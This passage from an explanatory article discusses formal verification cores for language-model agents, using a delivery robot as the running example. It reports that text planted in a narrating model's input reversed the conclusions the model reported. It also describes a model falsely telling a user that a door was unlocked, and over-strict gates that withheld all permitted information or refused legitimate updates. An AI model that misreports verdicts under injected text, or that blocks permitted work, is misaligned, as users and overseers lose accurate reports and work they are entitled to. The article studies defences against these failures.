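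To make that comparison, the program must work out the right conclusion from the verdict, and it can then give that conclusion to the user. Huang and Deng prove that any program that can reliably detect a wrong conclusion can also replace it. Printing the right conclusion is simpler in practice than checking the model's, which the program would first have to extract from the model's prose.

In tests of five small open-weight models, text planted in the narrating model's input often reversed the reported conclusion. A warning in the prompt reduced this but did not eliminate it. With neutral prompts, the only errors were four reversals by one model in 240 cases. Frontier models may do better, but the certificate would still not cover their sentences.

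The delivery robot's formal core could therefore print "No permitted route exists. The parcel is still in the store room." The language model could add an explanation underneath, but it would carry no guarantee, because no program can compute that explanation from the verdict alone.

What the model tells the user can also affect the goal record. Suppose the model wrongly says that the cleaners have already unlocked door A, and the user agrees to drop the condition. The change comes from an authorised person, so it passes every check on write access. To prevent this, the core should write the confirmation question itself, name the exact condition it is about to delete, and attach the latest reading from the lock.

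### The costs of a fixed core

A formal core enforces a wrong goal as strictly as a right one. Haryanto imagines a company whose goal record allows spending as long as the company has at least 45 minutes of cash left. The formal check would then allow an agent with $10,000 in the bank to hire 50 engineers at $200,000 each. Round-trip verification can find some bad translations before the core stores them, but it can't find a condition that the first translation left out. Haryanto considers the objection that the design merely replaces the problem of aligning a model with that of writing perfect goals, and replies that people should decide policy and that a written record makes clear who is responsible for it. The second language model might also notice that 45 minutes is absurd, which could well help, but its judgement is outside the formal guarantee.

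Strict rules can also preserve a false initial belief. If the robot initially believes that the corridor is blocked and a colleague says the trolley has gone, a contract that accepts only camera readings will keep the old belief as the leading one. The camera cannot correct it unless the robot goes to look. Lam and colleagues describe a similar drawback in their own design, which rejects any new statement that contradicts a protected fact. If a user moves house, for example, the agent may refuse the new address. Lam and colleagues consider distinguishing such an update from drift an unsolved problem.

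Alqithami's fallback eases this a little, since it can lower confidence in the old belief until the robot decides to check. The designer could also add a condition that accepts a colleague's word about the corridor, at the price of letting in some mistakes. Another remedy is to let old facts expire. Lam and colleagues give each memory a weight that falls with time:

```
weight = exp( −(t / η)^κ )
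```

Here η sets how quickly the weight falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at one hour and κ at 2, a fact has 78% of its weight after half an hour and 2% after two hours. But t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the fact, not since anyone last observed it. A robot that consults "the corridor is blocked" every few minutes would keep giving that belief a high weight without ever checking the corridor. For beliefs about a changing world, t should be measured from the last observation.

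A gate that is too strict will also refuse legitimate corrections and useful actions. In the privacy replay by Li and colleagues, the strictest policy exposed no forbidden information but removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A policy with finer rules kept everything permitted but leaked forbidden information at a rate of 1.7%. Much of the loss of permitted information therefore came from crude rules, though avoiding it meant accepting some leaks.

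Referring doubtful cases to a person creates a different burden. In a scenario Haryanto describes, someone receives 200 routine requests a day, reviews them with less and less care, and approves a dangerous one in the third week. Suggested remedies include ranking requests by their stakes and requiring a second approval for unusual ones. Li and colleagues likewise respond to the criticism of rigidity by reserving strict checks for critical actions, such as irreversible ones. Under that policy, the delivery robot would need permission to unlock door A but not to choose a different corridor.

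The remaining drawback is that the formal language cannot describe some worlds. This was the most common reason for failure in LogicGuard's household tests. One task was to put four plates in four boxes so that no box was empty. The automatically generated vocabulary treated every plate and box as a separate object, so the critic struggled to write a rule that covered all 24 arrangements.

StateGate turns an instruction into a formal check only if a program can decide whether the agent has followed it, lasting evidence exists, the instruction matters beyond a single stage, and the check captures its whole meaning. All other instructions stay in the prompt, where the guarantee does not apply. If a request has three conditions that the formal core enforces perfectly and one that the model meets 80% of the time, the agent meets the whole request only 80% of the time.

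Li and colleagues reply that a human norm needs a formal version only when it decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and that people can judge the rest. This division is reasonable, but something has to recognise when a case falls outside the formal rules. If the robot's domain file has no term for an alarm, the core cannot register a ringing alarm, and the language model has to detect it and alert someone.
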